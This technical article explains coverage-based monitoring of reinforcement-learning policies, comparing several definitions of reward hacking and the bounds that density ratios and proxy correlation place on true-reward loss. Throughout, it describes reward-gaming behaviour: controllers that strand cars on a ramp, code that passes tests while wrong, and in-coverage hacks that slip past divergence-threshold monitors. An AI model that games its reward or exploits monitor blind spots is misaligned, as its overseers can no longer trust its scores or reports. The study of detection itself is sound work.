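# Coverage-Based Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution and Reward-Hacked Policies

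## What does it mean for a policy to leave the region its data cover?

Coverage-based monitoring checks a newly trained AI system against an older one whose behaviour people have already examined. The monitor raises an alarm when the new system does things that rarely appear in the records of the old one. The method applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever brought more reward. Such training sometimes produces a program that raises its score in ways its designers never wanted, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Programs that do this often behave unusually, and the monitor looks for such behaviour.

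### The cars on the on-ramp

A much-used example is the traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learned controller drives the rest. For each of its cars, the controller receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets the car's acceleration. The state is the situation on the road at a given moment, the action is the chosen acceleration, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

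The designers in this story want people to get to work quickly, so the true reward is a short commute. Suppose they train the controller on average speed instead, because fast traffic and short commutes usually go together. Average speed is then the proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of the true one. Small networks trained this way learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. This raises average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to brake for anyone. It also raises average commute time, because the people in the stopped cars never arrive.

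Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the damage in their own experiments with the simulator. They defined true reward as negative total commute time, so scores closer to zero are better. A policy imitating human drivers scored about −2,280. The policy trained on speed alone scored −57,380, about 25 times worse, and one trained directly on commute time scored −930 (the last two scores are medians over five training runs). It was therefore possible to improve on human driving, but optimising speed made commutes longer.

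Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, and a monitor can use this fact. Here the human driving model is the reference policy (also called the "base policy" or "trusted policy"), the one whose behaviour people have checked. The newly trained controller is the candidate policy. The monitor needs a way to measure how far the candidate's behaviour has moved into regions where the reference policy left little data.

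### Occupancy and the density ratio

Comparing the two policies' actions state by state turns out to be too weak. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of diabetes patients, in which a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy does. The action probabilities stay close, but the small differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A comparison therefore has to include the states that a policy reaches. The occupancy measure does this. It is the share of time, discounted over the future, that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state-action pair:

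$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Here $P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes all the shares add up to 1. A policy's average discounted reward is then the reward of each pair times the share of time spent there, summed over pairs:

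$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function of this form, including a true reward that nobody can measure. This is the main reason to compare occupancies.

The comparison itself is a division. The density ratio says how much more often the candidate produces a state-action pair than the reference does:

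$$L(s,a)=\frac{\mu_{\text{cand}}(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

A car on the ramp can do one of three things, and the two policies differ in how often it does each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Reference | Candidate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges at once | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Merges after a short wait | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Stays stopped on the ramp | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 |

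Compared with the reference, the candidate merges at once a little more than half as often, waits briefly about as often, and stays stopped 30 times as often. The probability of merging at once falls by 0.30 and the probability of staying stopped rises by 0.29, so the two changes are nearly the same size. The ratios show how differently the checked data cover them. The data contain plenty of prompt merging, but each record of a stopped car has to count as thirty.

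The ratios average exactly 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities ($0.70\times0.57+0.29\times1.03+0.01\times30$, up to rounding). This is always true if the reference gives some probability to everything the candidate does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same ratio to turn an average over the candidate's behaviour into a weighted average over the reference's. Because of this use, the ratio is also called the importance weight.

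For a whole trajectory in the same environment, the ratio is found by dividing the candidate's probability of each action by the reference's and multiplying the results across all steps. These per-step ratios compound, so a candidate that is 1.5 times as likely as the reference to take each of six logged actions is about 11 times as likely to take all six.

### Changed worlds and changed policies

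The phrase "out of distribution" has several meanings, and much of the literature uses it for changes in the environment rather than for a hacked policy. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as detecting situations that an agent did not meet in its training environment, so the policy stays the same while the environment changes. It distinguishes sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which alter how the environment responds to actions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates a similar distinction by contrasting night driving after daytime training with a change in tyre friction. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts changes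 in the starting conditions and the reward as distributional shifts.

On the on-ramp, only the policy is new. The road, the cars and the sensors are the same as before. This is an out-of-distribution policy rather than an out-of-distribution input, and detectors built for inputs do not transfer directly. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), for instance, describes a detector that learns how the environment normally moves from one state to the next in order to flag abnormal transitions. But a car whose controller holds it at a standstill behaves just as physics predicts, so the detector could fail to raise an alarm. It could also raise one somewhat by accident, because the growing queue on the ramp is a state it has rarely encountered.

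A policy may also sometimes produce behaviour that no evaluation has sampled. If it does something harmful in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Seeing nothing in 1,000 episodes only shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate such low rates by steering models towards exploits that were still improbable early in training, then correcting the estimates for the steering. Early in training, the corrected estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

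A coverage monitor is designed for cases where the policy has changed. It assumes that the environment has stayed roughly the same, since a change in tyre friction would shift the occupancy measure even if the policy were unchanged. It also cannot evaluate behaviour that does not appear in its samples or logs.

### Never and rarely

A state-action pair that the reference policy never produces lies outside its support. The density ratio there has a zero in the denominator, and collecting more data from the same policy will not help. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee for policies that stay near the reference to candidates whose occupancy is zero wherever $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=0$. Liu and colleagues search for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. That correlation does not constrain the true reward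 on pairs the reference never visits, so without a condition like Laidlaw's, a candidate could visit pairs where the true reward is arbitrarily bad.

Thin coverage, where the reference policy does what the candidate does but only rarely, is the milder and probably more common problem. In the ramp example, if the true reward is 10 for merging at once, 8 for merging after a wait and −20 for staying stopped, the candidate's real average is 0.4. An analyst with 100 logged episodes from the reference policy can try to estimate this average by weighting each episode's reward by its density ratio. If the log contains one stopped car, with the other outcomes in their expected numbers, the estimate is exactly right. With no stopped car, which happens in about 37 per cent of such logs, the estimate is around 6.5. With two, it is around −5.7. The estimate varies this much, even though every outcome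 is inside the support, because it depends so heavily on one or two episodes.

Designers can give every action some chance of appearing in the data by making the reference policy act at random some of the time. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a study of a small language model playing the word-guessing game Wordle, used a reference policy that explored other words 15 per cent of the time, so each of the 156 allowed words could appear. If that 15 per cent is spread evenly, a word that the policy would otherwise never choose gets a probability of about 0.001, so its coverage is very thin even though the support is complete. If a candidate policy plays such a word nine times out of ten, the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's is above 900 on a single guess.

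Random actions also spread a policy over different states less than one might hope. A simulated driver that brakes at random has braking in its record, but it would have to choose to brake hundreds of times in a row to stop on the ramp for ten minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 logged trajectories from a single policy that randomised over all its actions. After reweighting, only about 1.5 of them effectively counted. When the logs came from a mixture of different policies, the figure rose to near 57 for the four candidates that resembled policies in the mixture. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) makes a related distinction for environments with hidden states. One condition rules out negligible probabilities for logged actions, and another requires the recorded histories to span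 the underlying states.

### Covered for what purpose?

Data can cover a candidate well for one purpose and badly for another. Training coverage concerns the data designers used to fit or check the proxy. When a reward function is learned from human judgements, people rate the outputs of a particular policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect the learned reward to track the true one on those outputs if it generalises well there. Evaluation coverage concerns the logs an analyst uses to score the candidate without running it. The reference policy, here called the logging policy, must have taken the candidate's actions often enough to give a stable estimate.

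The best logs for evaluating a candidate policy sometimes come from a different policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that shows a user one of two items, which produce a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The error of the estimate depends on how often the logs contain the candidate's choices and how noisy the rewards are, and the best logging policy matches neither of the two candidates considered.

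A policy can have one kind of coverage without the other. A log with a lot of random exploration may allow an accurate estimate of the candidate's average speed, even if nobody has checked whether speed is a useful measure when cars sit on the ramp. A monitor that works from logs measures evaluation coverage. Treating its alarm as a warning about the proxy assumes that the proxy was checked on behaviour similar to that in the logs. This is reasonable when the same reference policy was used to produce the logs and to check the proxy, and doubtful otherwise.

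### The premise and its two weak points

All of this assumes that a proxy deserves trust only where someone has checked it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some typical range of behaviour and choose a reward that fits it. The traffic example supports their argument. They found that higher speed was clearly correlated with shorter commutes over moments of simulated human driving. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over whole runs of their learned controllers, and it was negative in their merging scenario. The two calculations differ in more than who was driving, so the comparison isn't clean, but speed was a good proxy for the simulated human drivers and a bad one for the learned controllers in the merging scenario.

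The premise does not establish whether unchecked behaviour is harmful, and new behaviour may be good. A controller that finds a better way to merge will also do things that human drivers rarely do. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared hacked policies with policies trained on the true reward in four small grid environments. Often, no penalty on distance from a safe reference ranked the good policy above both the hacked one and the reference itself. In one environment, none did so in any of ten training runs. The Wordle study found a similar problem with monitoring, as its best honestly improved policy also fell below the coverage threshold.

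Familiar behaviour may also be bad, and the density ratio measures only frequencies, not reward. Suppose that the harm on the ramp came from the short waits, and that a candidate trained on speed merged at once with probability 0.10, waited with probability 0.89 and stayed stopped with probability 0.01. Its largest ratio would be about 3, against 30 for the candidate in the table, so a monitor set to catch the stopped cars could easily miss it. Such a policy is an in-coverage hack, meaning that it lowers the true reward by doing more of what the reference data already contain. Human checking of the reference does not rule this out, because Pan and colleagues require only that their trusted policy's reward be acceptable, and an acceptable driver can have bad habits for a candidate to amplify.

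## How is reward hacking defined relative to a reference policy?

A policy can lower the true reward only relative to something else, and researchers disagree about what to compare it with. Some compare any two policies, others fix a reference policy in advance, and one recent definition applies to single outputs and needs no comparison. An alarm from a coverage monitor can therefore be correct under one definition and false under another.

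### Any two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. It applies to two reward functions, $\tilde R$ (the proxy) and $R$ (the true reward), within an environment and a set of possible policies. The two are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi',\tilde R)>J(\pi,\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',R)<J(\pi,R)$$

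Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2. This proxy is hackable because switching from the second choice to the first raises the proxy and lowers the value to the owner. If the proxy instead rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change of rooms has that effect. So a proxy can leave something out and still be safe to optimise, at least for this robot.

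The definition has no reference policy because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about how training proceeds. Learning algorithms often produce suboptimal policies, and a better algorithm can suddenly produce quite different behaviour. They therefore asked whether switching from any policy to another with higher proxy reward could lower the true reward.

Nearly every proxy can be hacked once policies can be random, even the one that was safe for the cleaning robot without randomness. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in value. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 in value, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

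Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts for each state-action pair, which form the occupancy measure without its factor of $(1-\gamma)$. Expected return is a weighted sum of these counts, so a reward function ranks policies by how far they lie in one particular direction. If two reward functions correspond to different directions, then from any point with room to move on all sides, some step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The only exceptions are pairs that rank the policies identically and pairs in which at least one reward function gives every policy the same return.

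The proof needs only a policy set with some volume, so it still applies when the set is limited to policies with near-optimal proxy return or to almost deterministic policies. For finite policy sets, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, two reward functions that both distinguish between policies can only rank them in the same order or in reverse. The finite-set result has limited practical use because a neural network that can adjust its action probabilities continuously has infinitely many policies available.

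By this standard almost every proxy is hackable, including ones that work well. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They attribute much of the strictness to the definition's symmetry. A policy that solves climate change and washes no dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Hackability is also difficult to use for monitoring because it is a property of two reward functions, and judging a particular candidate policy requires choosing another policy to compare it with.

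### The reference policy as a threshold

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy in their definition to exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies and to set a threshold for bad performance. The exclusion is needed because training on the negative of the true reward will certainly lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. The threshold is needed because a policy trained on a proxy may turn out mediocre without being bad.

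A reward function $\tilde R$ is an r-correlated proxy, in their terms, if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0$$

The expectation weights each pair by the share of time the reference policy spends on it, so pairs the policy never visits have no weight. The standard deviations of the two rewards, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$, use the same weighting. The result is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and any value above zero is enough, however small.

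Given such a proxy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for it has a lower true reward than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$$

The proxy itself is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this threshold because a designer whose new policy falls below it might have done better to keep the reference policy.

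*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw's definition in a proof that a repaired reward function is not hackable, and calls the definition less strict than Skalse's. A policy that is optimal for the proxy scores at least as high on the proxy as the reference does. If it scores strictly higher but has a lower true reward, then the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, which is hackability in Skalse's sense. Apart from ties, then, a proxy that is hackable in Laidlaw's sense is also hackable in Skalse's. The reverse often fails, because the proxy may rank two policies in the set wrongly while its optimal policy still has a higher true reward than the reference.

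Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in the traffic simulation and four other settings. The table gives median true rewards for those four. Higher is better, and the trained policies had five runs each.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdown rules | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
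| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Language model | Uses a small, less robust model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | Adds reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five settings the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone brought the true reward below the reference policy's. Researchers already regarded these settings as examples of reward hacking, and three of them came from the study by Pan and colleagues. The results therefore show that the definition includes recognised cases, but not whether it would also include policies that people consider sound. In the language-model setting the "true" reward was a larger learned model of human preferences, and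 Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

### Leaving coverage explains hacking but does not define it

This definition uses only the candidate's average true reward. It does not include the density ratio or consider which state-action pairs the candidate visits. Laidlaw and colleagues introduce coverage afterwards to explain why the correlation breaks down. Their hacking policies mostly found state-action pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy was very unlikely to reach. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation for language models in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

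This fits the stopped cars on the ramp well. It is still a claim about what usually happens, and the definition allows in-coverage hacks, such as the candidate that makes too many cars wait briefly. Adding invented rewards to that example shows that it can meet both parts of the definition. Treat each car's outcome as a single state-action pair:

| Outcome | Share under reference | True reward | Proxy reward |
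|---|---|---|---|
| Merges at once | 0.70 | 10 | 5 |
| Merges after a short wait | 0.29 | 6 | 7 |
| Stays stopped on the ramp | 0.01 | −100 | −50 |

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.95 under the reference policy, but nearly all of it comes from the one car in a hundred that stays stopped, which receives a large penalty under both. Among the cars that merge, a higher proxy reward always means a lower true reward. The optimal policy for the proxy makes every car wait briefly. It raises the average proxy reward from 5.03 to 7 and lowers the average true reward from 7.74 to 6, so it meets the definition of reward hacking even though its largest density ratio is only 3.4.

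A four-state example from Laidlaw and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, although they built it to show that penalising differences in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement. The proxy and the true reward agree in two of the states and are opposites in the other two. The reference policy occasionally moves from a state with high true reward to one with high proxy reward, and the candidate policy is twice as likely to make that move at each step. The candidate gets more proxy reward and less true reward than the reference policy, but no state-action pair is more than 1.5 times as common under the candidate. The construction works for any correlation between 0 and 1, though the loss of true reward shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

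Something similar could happen in language models. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator reduces many different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. If the reference model already produces both, a candidate can shift towards fabrication without losing proxy reward or writing anything unfamiliar.

A policy can also lack coverage on a state-action pair without reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a case in which a policy can improve both the proxy and true rewards only by visiting a pair that the reference policy never visits. Such a policy is not hacking, since its true reward is higher than the reference policy's. How much coverage protects against a loss of true reward is therefore a separate question from how hacking is defined, and it needs its own theorem.

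### Accepted errors and the common ancestor

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define hacking for a narrower kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic verifier compares a model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, then gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Under this assumption, a hack is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests don't cover. This definition applies to individual responses, so it doesn't require a reference policy or an average over tasks.

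To describe a whole policy, they use the acceptance rate $p$ and the hacked share $q$, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. The rate of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. They then connect this to Skalse's pair of policies by asking when acceptance will be higher, and correctness lower, at some later moment in training than at an earlier one. In an idealised model of training as a smooth climb in reward, this happens exactly when, at some moment,

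$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. The reference policy is now an earlier version of the same model. The hacked share can grow throughout training without the inequality ever holding. The model then produces more hacks and more correct answers at the same time.

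If the verifier accepts every correct response, as they assume, the covariance between acceptance and correctness is $p(1-q)(1-p)$. This is positive whenever the reference policy gives some correct responses and some rejected ones. Almost any such verifier therefore qualifies as a correlated proxy under Laidlaw's definition, however many wrong answers it accepts.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* applies the idea of a reference policy in a two-stage test. Before training, a proxy counts as credible only if a competent policy scores at least 1.5 times as much on it as a random policy does, and if the proxy has a correlation of at least 0.30 with graded truth, a score that gives more credit for solving the word in fewer turns. A proxy that gave extra weight to yellow tiles, which mark a correct letter in the wrong place, passed with a correlation of 0.67.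 One that rewarded only yellow tiles failed at −0.16. After training, the test compares each policy with the common ancestor, the model from which all policies in the study descend. A policy counts as hacked if it scores higher than the ancestor on the proxy and lower on graded truth.

The Wordle study's definition resembles Laidlaw's, but it has a stricter standard for proxies, takes scores over whole games, and requires the proxy score to have risen. The last requirement changes how one policy is classified. The study fine-tuned the ancestor on the games in which it had earned the most total proxy reward, but the average proxy score fell from 0.391 to 0.365 and graded truth fell from 0.253 to 0.172. The study classed this policy as bad rather than hacked. Laidlaw's definition, read literally, would count it as hacked, because it was optimised for a correlated proxy and its true reward ended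 up below the reference policy's. The Wordle rule seems closer to ordinary usage here, since a policy that fails to raise the proxy has hardly exploited it.

### One policy, several verdicts

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify a policy that exploits the proxy on some tasks but is better than the reference on average. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a designer trains a coding model against automatic tests and then audits its answers to 100 tasks. The starting model and an expert-tuned model, both of which people have already checked, attempt the same tasks.

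| Model | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Candidate | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert-tuned model | 65 | 3 | 32 |

The candidate gives four times as many accepted wrong answers as the starting model and a third more correct answers. If the true reward is the number of correct answers, the verdicts are as follows.

| Definition | Candidate against starting model | Candidate against expert-tuned model |
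|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | This pair is no evidence that the proxy is hackable | This pair shows that the proxy is hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Not hacking | Hacking |
| Moya and colleagues (single responses) | 20 hacks | 20 hacks |
| Wordle study | Not hacked | Hacked |

Laidlaw's correlation condition makes no difference here, because acceptance and correctness correlate at about 0.90 under the starting model and 0.93 under the expert-tuned one. The candidate's answers are the same in both columns, so the change of reference alone changes every verdict except the count of accepted errors.

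A designer deciding whether to replace the starting model has a good reason to compare averages, and the candidate has the higher average. Someone who wants to know whether training taught the model to exploit the tests would learn more from the 20 accepted errors, which the averages don't show. The comparison of averages also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. So far a wrong answer that passes the tests has counted the same as one that fails them, but it may do more harm because the user has no warning. If each accepted error cancels out one correct answer, the starting model and the candidate both score 40. With any larger penalty, the candidate scores below the starting model and counts as hacking under Laidlaw's definition too.

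The Wordle study contains a real policy with this kind of split record. It solved 64.5 per cent of its games, against 53.0 per cent for the ancestor, but took longer over them, so its graded truth was lower, at 0.207 against 0.245. Its proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527. The policy counts as hacked if the true reward is graded truth, but as an improvement if it is the solve rate. It would also appear to be an improvement on graded truth against a weaker reference, such as the policy that the study classed as bad, which scored 0.172, although the two scores come from separate evaluations.

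A stronger reference policy is harder to improve on. In the traffic simulation, a controller with a true reward of −1,500 would do much better than simulated human driving, which scores −2,280, but much worse than the policy trained directly on commute time, which scores −930. Laidlaw and colleagues chose what they considered a natural reference policy for each setting, but their definition includes no rule for choosing one.

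The policy that produced a monitor's logs need not be the one that hacking is judged against. In the Wordle study, the logs came from a further-trained policy with a graded truth of 0.256, but hacking was judged against its ancestor, which scored 0.245. A proxy-trained candidate with a graded truth of 0.250 could not count as hacked under the study's rule, even though it would be worse than the policy that produced the logs.

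## What does staying inside coverage guarantee?

If a candidate policy spends its time much as the reference policy does, its average true reward cannot be very different from the reference policy's. Good coverage therefore limits the harm a candidate can do, even when nobody can measure the true reward. But coverage alone doesn't show whether the candidate is better or worse than the reference policy. Guaranteeing an improvement also requires knowing the gain in proxy reward and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy.

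### How far the average reward can move

Two policies' average rewards differ only because the policies spend different shares of their time on each state-action pair:

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)\,R(s,a)$$

Each policy's shares add up to 1, so the differences add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the sum unchanged. A convenient constant is the reference policy's own average reward. Each difference in shares also equals $\mu_{\text{ref}}(L-1)$, where $L$ is the density ratio, so

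$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)\,(R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between the density ratio and the reward. It is negative when the candidate mostly does more of what earns a below-average reward.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how large such an average can be. In either direction, the average of a product cannot exceed the root mean square of one factor times the root mean square of the other. For the reward factor, the root mean square is the standard deviation $\sigma_R$. For the ratio factor, it is the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

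$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)^2\big]$$

which is the variance of the density ratio and equals zero when the two occupancy measures are the same. Putting these together gives the basic bound:

$$\big|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\big|\le\sigma_R\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the first on-ramp example, the candidate kept cars stopped 30 times as often as the reference policy did. The chi-squared divergence is about 8.5, nearly all of it from the stopped cars. With true rewards of 10 for merging at once, 8 for merging after a wait and −20 for staying stopped, the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is 3.06. The average reward can therefore change by at most 8.95. It falls from 9.12 to 0.40, a loss of 8.72, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

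A monitor that measured only the divergence could use this inequality directly. A divergence of 0.04, for instance, limits the change to a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. But $\sigma_R$ depends on the true reward. If a stopped car were worth −2,000 instead of −20, perhaps because some of the cars are ambulances, the standard deviation would rise from about 3 to about 200, and the same two policies could differ by as much as 584.

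### When a higher proxy reward guarantees improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a one-sided bound for any proxy that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

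The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and a designer can measure it. The second term is a deduction for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. It grows with the divergence and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. Dividing by $r$ converts the result from proxy units into true-reward units. The theorem applies only if the candidate stays inside the reference policy's support.

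The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again. It standardises both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$. Its average under the candidate is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ by the basic bound. The proxy gain is therefore at most this bound plus $r$ times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

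Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.6$. A candidate with a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations has a true gain of at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8=0.375$. Another candidate has a larger proxy gain, 1.2, but a divergence of 9. Its deduction is $0.6\times\sqrt{9}=1.8$, so the bound is $(1.2-1.8)/0.8=-0.75$. The second candidate may still be the better policy, but the theorem guarantees only that its true reward is no more than 0.75 standard deviations below the reference policy's.

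Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can never exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times the square root of the divergence. This ceiling is lower for a weaker proxy, despite the factor $1/r$. At a divergence of 1, it is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and only about 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the correlation $r$, which involves the unseen true reward. The first candidate's bound stays positive only while $r$ is above about 0.44. For a learned reward, people can sometimes establish a minimum value for $r$. If the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20 per cent of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least 0.8, by another result from Laidlaw and colleagues. Checking this requires measuring the true reward on a sample of that behaviour. For a hand-written proxy such as average speed, somebody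 would likewise have to measure commute times on a sample.

Failing to obtain a positive bound is weak evidence against a candidate. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some covered policy improves both rewards, yet no covered policy has a positive bound. For every such correlation, they also construct environments in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward. Designers have no general rule for determining in advance which kind of environment they have.

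### The part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out

The theorem has a simple geometric picture. Treat each standardised reward function as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation between two rewards as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. At a correlation of 0.8 the angle is about 37 degrees. The true reward is then the sum of two parts, one along the proxy and one at right angles to it:

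$$Z=r\,\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

Here $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ are the standardised true and proxy rewards, and $E$ is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the traffic simulation, $E$ would include the waiting time of cars on the ramp, to the extent that average speed does not reflect it.

The change from reference to candidate is an arrow too, with length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along the proxy is the proxy gain, which the designer can measure; call it $g$. The rest has length $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ and points in some direction at right angles to the proxy. In the worst case it points exactly opposite to $E$, so

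$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

with all gains in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues prove this version of the bound by solving for the least favourable true reward. It gives 0.46 for the first worked candidate and −0.69 for the second, against 0.375 and −0.75 from Theorem 5.1. The two bounds always have the same sign, so the newer one identifies no additional policies as safe. It only promises a larger gain, or a smaller possible loss, for a given policy.

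Both become positive when $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the fraction of the change that is in the direction of the proxy, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At a correlation of 0.8 the required fraction is 0.6, and the two candidates have 0.9 and 0.4. A monitor that only compares divergence with a fixed threshold doesn't measure this fraction, so it may flag a policy with a large divergence and a correspondingly large proxy gain, and pass one that changed little but mostly in directions uncorrelated with the proxy.

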